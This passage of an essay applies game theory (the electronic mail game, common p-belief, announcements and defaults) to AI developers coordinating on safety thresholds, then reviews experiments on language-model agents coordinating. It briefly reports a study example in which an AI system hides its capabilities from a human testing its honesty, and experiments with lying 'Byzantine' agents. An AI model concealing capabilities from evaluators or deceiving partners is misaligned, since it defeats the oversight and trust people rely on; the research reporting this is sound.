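With the numbers above, A adopts S as soon as it has found a flaw and sent the notice, and B adopts S if it receives the notice. A is 90 per cent sure that B will follow, well above the 67 per cent it needs. B is certain of A. The developers could also agree to wait for a confirmation, or for a confirmation of the confirmation. In each case, the sender of the last agreed message switches without knowing whether it arrived. The following results are calculated for the case where the flaw is real, leaving out the small cost of the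 messages:

| Messages they agree to require | Both switch | One switches alone | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 73% | 8% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 35% | 4% | 0.31 |

Extra confirmations slightly reduce the risk that one developer switches alone, but they greatly reduce the chance that both switch. Automatic confirmations are even worse, because there is no agreed last message. A developer that would have acted on 90 per cent confidence waits for a receipt instead, and when none arrives, its confidence falls to 47 per cent.

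Binmore and Samuelson could not show that developers would settle on the short exchange. Evolutionary pressure eliminates the equilibrium in which developers ignore messages, but not the equilibria that require longer chains of confirmations. If each developer expects the other to require ten messages, it has to require ten as well.

De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, argues that long chains of messages break down if developers can send a message without having received the one before. Suppose they have agreed to require three messages: A's notice, B's reply and A's confirmation. The notice gets lost, but A sends the confirmation anyway, so B receives a confirmation of a reply it never sent. B should read this as an attempt to rescue the plan rather than as cheating, and adopt S, because A would have no reason to send anything unless there was a flaw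 and A planned to switch. But then A has no need to wait for B's reply. Only equilibria with at most one confirmation pass the standard tests that de Jaegher applies.

### Stopping after a few steps

Another reply is that nobody reasons as far as the mail game requires. In *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, Shi and Naumov (2024) describe a family of models in which people reason a limited number of steps and assume that others reason fewer.

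Suppose a developer that does no such reasoning adopts S as soon as it knows about the flaw. A developer that reasons one step assumes its partner does this. If it is A, it waits for one reply, because without one it would be only 47 per cent sure that B knows, but if it is B, it adopts S on the first notice. By the same reasoning, a developer that reasons three steps waits for two messages from its partner, and one that reasons five steps waits for three.

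Only unlimited reasoning therefore stops the switch. Two developers that each reason three steps both switch if the first four messages arrive, which happens 66 per cent of the time. Experiments on focal points by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggested that people reason only a step or two ahead, which is encouraging because shallower reasoning requires fewer confirmations. But a company that puts a decision through several committees may reason further ahead, and would then demand more confirmations than a less careful partner expects to send.

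### Common p-belief

If common knowledge is out of reach, developers need a weaker condition that is still strong enough to act on. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, relaxed the certainty required at each level of knowledge. Requiring only a finite number of levels would not be enough, as the mail game shows.

Let p be a level of confidence, such as 0.9. A fact is *common p-belief* when all the people involved are at least p sure of it, each is at least p sure that the others are that sure, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet found an equivalent condition that replaces this infinite list with two steps. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and everyone believes the fact with probability at least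 p whenever that event happens.

Suppose a regulator announces the S default in an online meeting. Each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of attending, and nobody can see who else is there. If both attend, each knows that it attended and is 90 per cent sure that the other did. The event "both attended" is therefore 0.9-evident, and the default is common 0.9-belief.

That is enough for most types to follow it. If everyone who attends adopts S, a developer of type 0.2 is 90 per cent sure its partner will adopt S and needs to be only 80 per cent sure. A developer of type 0.05 needs to be 95 per cent sure, so this meeting would not persuade it.

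In the mail game, no event can serve the same purpose as the meeting at the level of confidence the developers need. Suppose both plan to switch once B has received five messages. If A has sent its fifth message and heard nothing since, it is only 47 per cent sure that the message arrived. The same doubt arises for any other number, so exchanging more messages moves the doubt to a later message without reducing it.

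This also shows when the mail game is harmless. Suppose the flaw gives A and B their usual types, 0.8 and 0.4, and the payoffs of the base game. A needs to be only 20 per cent sure that B will adopt S. If A's notice goes unanswered, A is still 47 per cent sure that B received it, so A adopts S. B can work this out, so once it has the notice, it is certain that A will adopt S with or without a reply. B therefore adopts S too, although it would have preferred L.

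One developer willing to act on 47 per cent confidence is therefore enough to break the chain. In the base game, any developer of type 0.53 or above can break it. A pair stays trapped by silence only if both developers need more confidence than that, as they do in a stag hunt where a developer loses a lot by being strict alone.

### Two defaults at once

Suppose one jurisdiction's default rule applies the strict threshold when developers disagree, and another's applies the lenient one. If both rules are equally well known and neither takes precedence, each developer can cite a rule that supports its own standard. A and B must then choose again whether to insist or give way. When types are evenly spread, 5/9 of disagreements end in a mismatch, the same share as with no default.

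Even a rule that few developers follow can do a lot of damage to the main one. Suppose everyone knows the strict default except for one developer in ten, which has heard only of the lenient rule and follows it. In this calculation from the model, types are again evenly spread and the developers have already disagreed:

1. Of the developers that prefer S, 90 per cent adopt it.
2. A developer that prefers L and knows the strict default is therefore 90 per cent sure of its partner. It complies if its type is at least 0.1, which is true of four in five.
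3. Of all the developers that prefer L, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent adopt S.
4. The two sides mismatch with probability 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.72, or about 32 per cent.

When one developer in ten has the wrong rule in mind, nearly a third of disagreements end in a mismatch. If every developer that knew the strict default followed it, the figure would be 18 per cent. The other 14 points come from developers that know the rule but don't follow it because they are not sure enough that their partners will.

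If the share rises to one in five, the strict default breaks down completely. Each row of the table shows how developers respond to the row above:

| Step | Developers preferring S that adopt S | Developers preferring L that adopt S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% |
| 2 | 77% | 43% |
| 3 | 69% | 30% |
| 4 | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

At first, just over half of the developers that prefer L refuse to adopt S. This makes those with the mildest preference for S give way, which makes the others even less confident. Everyone ends up with L after a disagreement, although four in five know that the strict rule is supposed to apply. The tipping point is a share of about 19 per cent.

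The simplest fix is for both jurisdictions to state which rule applies when their laws conflict. "The stricter rule applies" would work if both laws said it, but not if each law gave itself priority. Sometimes there is no conflict in practice, because a developer can adopt the strict threshold if the other law merely permits the lenient one. Laws that require different tests are harder to reconcile, since no threshold on one test satisfies the law that requires the other.

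### When only one side has heard

A default can also be unknown to one of the developers. Suppose the default is S and any developer that has heard of it assumes that its partner has too, and so follows it. A developer that has not heard of it behaves as it would without a default, which means that it insists two thirds of the time and gives way one third of the time. The chance of a mismatch after a disagreement then depends on who has heard:

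| Who has heard of the S default | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 |
| Only the developer that prefers L | 1/3 |
| Neither | 5/9 |
| Only the developer that prefers S | 2/3 |

A developer that prefers the strict standard often adopts it without having heard of the default rule, so telling it about the rule changes little. Telling it can also do harm, because a developer that knows the rule never accepts the lenient standard, even when its partner hasn't heard of the rule and insists on that standard, and the two then mismatch. Publicising a strict default only among developers that already prefer strict standards can therefore be worse than not announcing it. A regulator that can reach only some developers should start with those that prefer the lenient standard.

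### One name for two tests

Suppose all the messages arrive and both developers announce "strict". They can still end up with different standards if they mean different things by the word.

This could happen with the thresholds that developers publish now. OpenAI's cyber threshold, for example, is based on capability, while Google DeepMind's is based on added harm. Two companies could agree to apply extra security "at high cyber risk", each run its own test, and later discover that one had applied the safeguard to a model that the other would have released without it.

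Let m be the chance that two developers that both say "strict" have the same test in mind, and suppose everyone understands "lenient" to mean the same older standard. If m is 0.7, developers that agree on "strict" match only 70 per cent of the time. Their average payoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.53, even though neither has done anything wrong.

Ambiguity also affects what developers announce. Suppose the default is L. A developer of type u whose partner says S gets mu on average from saying S too, and 1 − u from saying L. If the partner says L, the outcome is L whatever the developer says. The developer therefore says S only if u is above 1/(1 + m), or about 0.59 when m is 0.7. Types between 0.50 and 0.59 prefer S but say L, because they would rather have a standard they are sure to share. A vague strict standard thus loses support to a clear lenient one, and a count of announcements would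 understate how many developers want to be strict.

Both developers might also mean the same test without knowing it. A may have studied B's framework and confirmed that the tests are identical, but not know whether B has studied A's. If B is unsure, it might retreat to L at the last moment. This second kind of doubt is less serious when both prefer S, because each then needs less than 50 per cent confidence that the other will keep to S. A developer of type 0.6, for example, can tolerate a 60 per cent chance that its partner will retreat.

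Words usually get their shared meaning from a community. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all had to learn it to get a licence. AI developers have no equivalent requirement for the term "high risk". A glossary would help only if developers had to use it to take part, so that each could count on the others having read it.

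The meaning of an announcement also depends on the plan behind it. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must infer information from one another's moves. A player who knows her partner's strategy can learn from the partner's move, and the partner can safely make some moves only if he knows she will understand them. Similarly, "we prefer S" tells B what A will do only if B knows that A follows the announce-then-default procedure. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that common knowledge of strategies is necessary to solve a version of the problem of agreeing on one of two values. Their result concerns knowledge rather than probability, so it doesn't rule out agreement between developers willing to act on 80 or 90 per cent confidence.

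### Playing different games

A and B may also misjudge what game they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) shows how to represent agents that hold different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs. In its example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly and will deploy it only if it does. The system wrongly believes that the human cannot see its capabilities and that the test is meant to rule out dangerous ones. If its capabilities are high, it hides them, so the human doesn't deploy it. Each acts sensibly in the game it believes it is playing, but the outcome is not an equilibrium of either game.

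Something similar could happen to A and B after both have announced S. Suppose B wants to match, but A suspects that B is racing and will adopt L despite its announcement. In the base game, a developer of type 0.8 should still adopt S unless it thinks the chance that the other is racing is above 80 per cent. In the stag hunt from earlier, where a developer that is strict alone gets 0 and a lenient one gets at least 0.4, A would adopt L if it thought that chance was above one third. B would then be strict alone, and might well conclude that A had been racing.

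### Knowledge that spreads through a network

With more than two developers, information often travels through intermediaries. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) ask when people in a network can act on such information if each needs to coordinate only with immediate neighbours.

In their model, a risky action yields a gain only if conditions are favourable and all of a person's neighbours take it too. A safe action always yields zero. For developers, the risky action might be switching to a stricter standard that is worthwhile only if a danger is real and the firms they work with directly also switch. Each person gets one imperfect signal about the conditions and then sees the signals of everyone within a certain distance. As that distance grows, everyone becomes almost certain of the truth.

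Whether people can coordinate on a risky action depends on the shape of their network. On a line, such as a chain of suppliers, they take only the safe action if the risky one requires enough confidence in others, no matter how far along the line they can see. On a two-dimensional grid, they can coordinate on the risky action.

The reason is that each person's neighbours see signals that the person does not. Suppose everyone sees signals up to ten steps away. On a line, each person sees 21 signals, and each neighbour sees one that the person doesn't. On a grid, those numbers are 221 and 21.

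A neighbour is easier to predict when there are many unseen signals than when there is only one, because the signals average out. If the danger is real and each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that most of 21 unseen signals are right is about 97 per cent. On the line, someone whose evidence is only just strong enough must worry that the one unseen signal will lead the neighbour to decide the other way. The neighbour has the same worry about the next person, and the doubt spreads along the line much as it spreads from message to message in the mail game. Rospuskova and colleagues describe their argument as a spatial version of Rubinstein's.

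This suggests that developers should share safety evidence widely rather than pass it from firm to firm. But the model assumes an infinite network in which everyone reports their signal honestly. Real developers may have reasons to hold back bad news.

The advice also depends on what developers need to agree on. Rospuskova and colleagues contrast their model, in which there is a truth to discover, with a related one in which people only need to make the same arbitrary choice, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the related model, a line can do better than a grid. Their own model fits evidence that a danger is real, while the related one fits a choice between two equally good test formats.

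### What publicity adds

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to explain how a public statement can be informative even if everyone already knows what it says. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy.

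Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was the muddy one. Since he didn't, she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. Without the announcement, Alice could not have concluded this, because she would not have known that Bob knew there was any mud. Having the father tell each child privately would not have helped.

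People seem to respond to this difference. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) had participants choose whether to risk trying to coordinate with a partner, and varied how the two learned the payoffs. More people took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or each had found out separately. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category.

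We would also expect this result if people simply estimated how likely their partner was to act. A loudspeaker makes it more likely that the partner has heard, and that the partner thinks you have heard. People who follow the 1 − u condition would therefore take more risks after a broadcast, even without a special concept of common knowledge. Under either explanation, a regulator should announce the default where developers can see each other listening.

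An announcement works best if it reaches everyone or no one. Suppose a regulator e-mails developers A and B separately, and each e-mail independently has a 90 per cent chance of arriving. A developer that receives one is 90 per cent sure that the other did too. If the regulator instead makes a single broadcast, with a 90 per cent chance of reaching both developers and a 10 per cent chance of reaching neither, a developer that hears it is certain that the other did too. Each developer has the same 10 per cent chance of missing the news either way, but a developer of type 0.05, which needs 95 per cent confidence, complies only after the broadcast. Coles and Shorrer (2012), in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, likewise find that groups can act together if their messages arrive in a closely enough correlated way.

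A series of smaller public meetings is a poor substitute for one that everyone attends. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all at once, and shows that coordinated action can still be impossible. If A meets B and B then meets C, A still has to guess what C knows.

### Registries and receipts

A public registry could list each developer's current threshold, the exact test behind it and the default that applies if thresholds differ. This would fix several of the failures above. A developer that missed an announcement could look it up, two firms that used the same name for different tests would see from their entries that the tests differ, and a clause could state which of several rival defaults takes precedence. The registry would need to be the only one of its kind, or at least have priority over any others.

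But a registry shows only that developers could have read something. In De Jaegher's version of the mail game, which follows Binmore and Samuelson, paying attention lowers a player's payoff, as sending messages does, and a player that isn't paying attention receives nothing. Similarly, checking a web page that changes every few months takes effort, and a developer that doesn't check will miss a change. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B last looked before the default changed from L to S, it can be only 70 per cent sure that B will follow the new default. That is enough for A to follow it too if A is type 0.4, but not if A is type 0.2.

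Confirming receipt closes most of this gap. Developers could confirm by a fixed date that they have read each change, with the rule that nobody needs to confirm the confirmation. The rule is as important as the confirmation, because it lets both sides know which message is the last. Larger groups may need more confirmations. In *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2015), making more confirmations available reduces joint action between two players but can help when there are several.

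These arrangements do not lower the confidence a developer needs. A developer of type 0.05 must still be 95 per cent sure of its partner, so even small doubts will keep the firms that most dislike a strict default from following it. The arrangements also do not show whether a partner wants to match. A developer that planned to undercut the shared threshold could attend the meeting, complete its registry entry and confirm every change on time. Its rivals would learn what it had read and promised, but not which threshold it was applying to its models.

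## How language-model agents coordinate

The theory assumes that A and B pursue their own payoffs, reason about each other and judge every announcement by the speaker's motives. People in laboratory experiments only partly behave this way. To test whether AI agents do, researchers have a language model play the game. A prompt describes the game and any messages, and the model's reply counts as its move.

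### Matching in silence

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each built around a simple game. Each model advised one side of a story and, in a separate run, the other side. The two sides exchanged no messages.

In 180 of the stories, the two sides only had to pick the same option, and the models did so 80 per cent of the time. In another 141, each side preferred a different option, as A and B do, and the models matched 47 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if each had chosen by coin toss. The rate ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

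Models succeeded in the easier stories partly because of the order of the options. In a version that showed the payoffs as numbers, they matched 85 per cent of the time, but this fell by 10.5 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options. The first option had served as a focal point. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points. Two companies that write their own prompts might list the standards in different orders.

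*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered 28 multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured central options, while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often produced a long argument and then picked the first option on a shuffled list.

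Aharon and colleagues also used a game with a conflict of interest. Two players each assign discs on a board either to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disc's owner, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. Playing against recorded human choices, it earned about 28.5 points and the humans earned 32. A smaller version of the model earned the same, but its human partners earned only 19. Distance gives each disc an obvious owner in this game, but A and B have no comparable cue for whose threshold should apply.

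### Shared training as an unstated default

Two copies of one model have learned the same associations, so they might choose the same option without any rule. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, looked for this effect in about 53,000 runs with 13 models. They told each model that its counterpart was the same model and had it choose once, without messages. They scored each pair from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for doing as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium.

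Gemini 3.5 Flash scored perfectly in five of the seven types of two-player game. Most of the smaller open models scored above 0 when both players wanted the same outcome, but several scored far below 0 in the battle of the sexes, where Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. If a match is worth 3 to one player and 2 to the other, as in one of the paper's examples, that score means matching about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the mixed equilibrium.

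Thinking alike helps two agents coordinate only if it leads them to the same standard. Suppose two copies have types of 0.8 and 0.4. They adopt S and L respectively if each chooses its own favourite, and L and S if each defers to the other's preference. They match if both choose the standard with the higher total value, but this requires knowing each other's types. When types are private, shared training works as a default only if it leads both agents to a particular standard regardless of their preferences.

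The same similarity is harmful when agents need to act differently. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Small models overloaded it in about 54 per cent of rounds and large ones in about 73 per cent. In two of the set-ups, agents choosing at random with suitable odds would have overloaded it about 26 to 31 per cent of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning, though they did not fully control the comparison between small and large models.

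It is also unclear how much it matters that the agents know they are alike. Sinishaw and colleagues told every pair that they were alike, so their results do not show whether the pairs would have matched without being told.

Agents built on different models have less in common. Aharon and colleagues found that matching improved substantially when all the models came from one family. Cobben and colleagues report that mixed pairs chose the socially best outcome 6 points less often than pairs of the same model. That average includes games where matching is not the problem, so the gap could be much larger in some games. If one model chose S nine times in ten and another chose L nine times in ten, each would match a copy of itself 82 per cent of the time, but they would match each other only 18 per cent of the time.

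A and B build rival models, and each would probably use its own. Even if both models tended to pick the same standard today, an update to either could change that without anyone noticing.

### Does the content of a message matter?

A message might help by conveying a plan, or merely by adding text to the prompt. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tried to separate these two effects. They used four open models, small by current standards at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 19,200 pairs of agents that each played ten rounds. In half the pairs, both agents wrote one sentence before each round and saw the other's sentence before acting. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a game in which each player hopes the other will give way, and one in which cooperating is always best. The study did not test the battle of the sexes.

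The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent, but much of the drop came from ending an odd pattern in two of the models. Without messages, 92 per cent of Qwen agents and 83 per cent of Granite agents switched after every round, even when one action was always better.

Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game. Steadiness alone would not show agreement, since two agents that each kept repeating a different action would count as perfectly steady.

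Lorè and colleagues then replayed decisions from the games with messages and changed only the latest message. The table shows how much each version reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message:

| Model | Partner's real message | Unrelated text | Unrelated text labelled as the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
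| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

Irrelevant text produced more than half the benefit of a real message for Qwen, and all of it for Falcon. All four models were steadier after a real message than after nonsense labelled as the partner's, so content matters. But part of that difference may arise because nonsense from a partner makes the models less steady. Compared with no message, a real one steadied only Qwen and Falcon.

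Qwen also became just as steady when it received its own message labelled as the partner's. It seems to have responded to a plausible plan that appeared to come from the partner, whether or not it did.

The replays leave out the effect of earlier messages, which may be large. Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points in actual play, although its partner's latest message made almost no difference.

In a further test, a message's effect on the models depended on what the partner had just done. For example, a self-serving message made Gemma less steady than a friendly one did after the partner had cooperated, but steadier after the partner had defected.

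### Two games, two effects of talk

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) compared the prisoner's dilemma with the battle of the sexes. They ran 4,320 prisoner's dilemma games and 1,420 battle of the sexes games with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Games lasted one round or ten. The prompt told each agent to be cooperative or selfish but did not reveal the other agent's personality. When communication was allowed, each agent sent one message before every round.

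Buscemi and colleagues conclude that talk fostered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Their results support this mainly for Llama, which did better with talk in Arabic and in most English settings, but worse in Vietnamese. GPT-4o generally did slightly worse with talk in all three languages.

In the battle of the sexes, a match gave one agent a reward of 10 and the other 7, and a mismatch gave both nothing. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly and stayed below that level. Llama improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them, although in Vietnamese its rewards were at least as high with messages. The confidence intervals are wide, so the evidence that messages did harm is weak, but the results show no clear benefit from them.

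Theory predicts a benefit. In Farrell's model, a single round of announcements with these payoffs would cut mismatches from 52 to 29 per cent.

The most likely explanation is that different kinds of conversation work in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can promise to cooperate, and if both keep the promise, they get the result they wanted. Two copies of one model tend to write the same thing, which does no harm in that game but is a problem in the battle of the sexes, where the agents match only if one insists and the other gives way. Human pairs matched far more often when only one person could speak, but here both agents always spoke.

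Buscemi and colleagues measured the messages' length and most common words but did not analyze what the agents proposed, so this explanation remains untested. Messages may also have distracted the agents from the record of past rounds, which was all they had to go on when they could not communicate. Taking turns would have solved the ten-round game, but models may be bad at that too. Mori and Johnson cite earlier work by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 could not coordinate with a partner that simply alternated.

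An offer to give way can make things worse if the other side believes it. Cobben and colleagues added messages to stories based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Models that predicted the other side would swerve often went straight, and crashes rose from 6 to 26 per cent. Of the five remedies the researchers tried, private recommendations from a neutral mediator worked best, raising the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points across all the games.

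### When one agent lies

An agent might also announce one thing and do another. Computer scientists call a participant that may deceive the others *Byzantine*, after a puzzle about treacherous generals. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied such agents in 720 trials of a stag hunt, mostly with four players.

Each trial had five rounds, and every player broadcast one word before each round. A player that hunted stag got 10 if the other three did too and nothing otherwise, while a player that hunted hare always got 3. Stag is therefore the better choice for a player that thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the other three will all hunt stag.

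Each group combined players from different model families, which in the main version were Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. In groups without a liar, all four players hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. Models from different families can therefore coordinate well when they can communicate and share a goal.

El Mir and colleagues then made one randomly chosen player always announce "stag" and always hunt hare. This made a successful hunt impossible by construction, so the result to look at is what the other three did. Their choices of stag fell from 89 to 50 per cent on average:

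| Share of the other players choosing stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

A liar that hunted hare only half the time did less damage. The other agents chose stag 61 per cent of the time, and 12 per cent of hunts succeeded.

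Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually returned to stag at least once. The models that returned to stag earned 0.45 a round, compared with 2.42 for those that stayed with hare.

GPT-4o does not fit the two stable types of behaviour that El Mir and colleagues describe. In groups of four, it gave up on stag in all 27 of its trials as an honest player, but in groups of five and six, it did so in only 10 of 27.

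### Who can hear whom

The same experiment varied which messages each player could see, this time without a liar. In a ring, each player saw the messages of two neighbours. In a star, one central player saw every message and the others saw only the central player's. Some groups knew about these limits and others did not:

| Who saw whose messages | All four chose stag, limits disclosed | All four chose stag, limits not disclosed |
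|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing messages did little harm and that cooperation collapsed because players were uncertain about what they could not see. This agrees with the theory of common knowledge, in which doubt about what others have heard can be enough to prevent joint action. However, the models were more cautious than the payoffs required, since a player in the ring could see all but one message and needed to be only 30 per cent sure that the group would cooperate.

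But the comparison is flawed because the prompts that did not disclose the limits also left out the number of players, and an agent that does not know there are four players cannot tell that a message is missing. The wording seems to have mattered by itself, since success still differed by 30 points in the top row, where no messages were hidden.

In a star network with no liar, players chose stag, the cooperative option, 24 per cent of the time. A liar at the centre reduced the other players' rate to 13 per cent, while a liar at the edge left it about the same, at 28 per cent. The central position matters because every other player relies on the central player's message. In a group of developers, whoever relays the announcements would have similar power.

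### A test of announcements with a default

None of these studies combines private preferences, announcements and a stated default. Buscemi and colleagues come closest. Their agents had hidden personalities and sent messages in a battle of the sexes game, but they knew each other's payoffs and had no rule for disagreements. Cobben and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out private information.

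An experiment to fill the gap could use A and B's game as it stands:

1. Draw each agent's type at random between 0 and 1 and show it only to that agent.
2. Tell both agents the payoffs, how the types were drawn and any rule in force, and tell them that the other has read the same text.
3. Let them exchange announcements, if the condition allows it.
4. Have each choose a standard without seeing the other's choice.

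The theory makes these predictions:

| Condition | Mismatches | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no rule, each follows its own preference | 50% | 0.375 |
| Fixed rule: always S | 0% | 0.500 |
| Announcements without a default | 28% | 0.51 |
| Announcements with S, L or a coin toss as the default | 0% | 0.625 |
| Each reports its type as a number, and S applies if the sum is above 1 | 0% | 0.625 |

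In the last condition, a coin flip decides the outcome when the sum is exactly 1. The prediction is based on every agent exaggerating to 0 or 1, whereas honest agents would average 0.667. Language models might do better than the theory predicts, as people in York did to some extent when most of them told the truth about how much they cared.

Average payoffs would not show where the procedure fails, so the experimenters should also record:

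- how often agents announce the standard they really prefer, especially those with types near one half;
- how often agents that announce the same standard then adopt it;
- how often agents follow the default after a disagreement, by type;
- how likely each agent thought its partner was to follow the default, asked after it has chosen.

An agent's response to a default should be interpreted alongside its belief about its partner. An agent of type 0.2 needs to be 80 per cent sure that its partner will adopt S before it adopts S itself. If it disobeys an S default when it is only 60 per cent sure, it is acting sensibly. If it disobeys when it is 95 per cent sure, it is not pursuing its payoff, and the theory does not describe it. A simpler check is to tell an agent of type 0.8 that its partner will certainly adopt L. The agent should then adopt L too, because it would receive 0.2 rather than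 nothing.

Experiments should run every condition with copies of one model and with models from different families. The copies should be told that they are copies in some runs and not in others. Without announcements or a stated default, copies may well choose the same standard more often than mixed pairs do. With a stated default, the theory predicts that copies and mixed pairs will match equally often. If mixed pairs still matched less often, the matches between copies would be partly due to shared training as well as to the rule.

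The names of the standards could bias the results, because a model trained to be cautious may choose anything called "strict". The experimenters could use invented names, shuffle their order separately for each agent, and then repeat the test with the real words. With invented names, an S default and an L default should work equally well. If only the S default worked with the real words, the agents would be responding to the word "strict" rather than following the default rule.

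Two further conditions would test the theory's claims about knowledge of the default and the content of announcements. In one, only one agent learns of the S default and wrongly assumes that its partner has too. A third of disagreements should end in a mismatch if that agent prefers L, and two thirds if it prefers S. In the other condition, which has no default, unrelated text replaces the announcements, as in Lorè and colleagues' replays. Mismatches should then return to 50 per cent. With 400 pairs in each condition, the margin of error on a mismatch rate would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell 28 per cent from 50.
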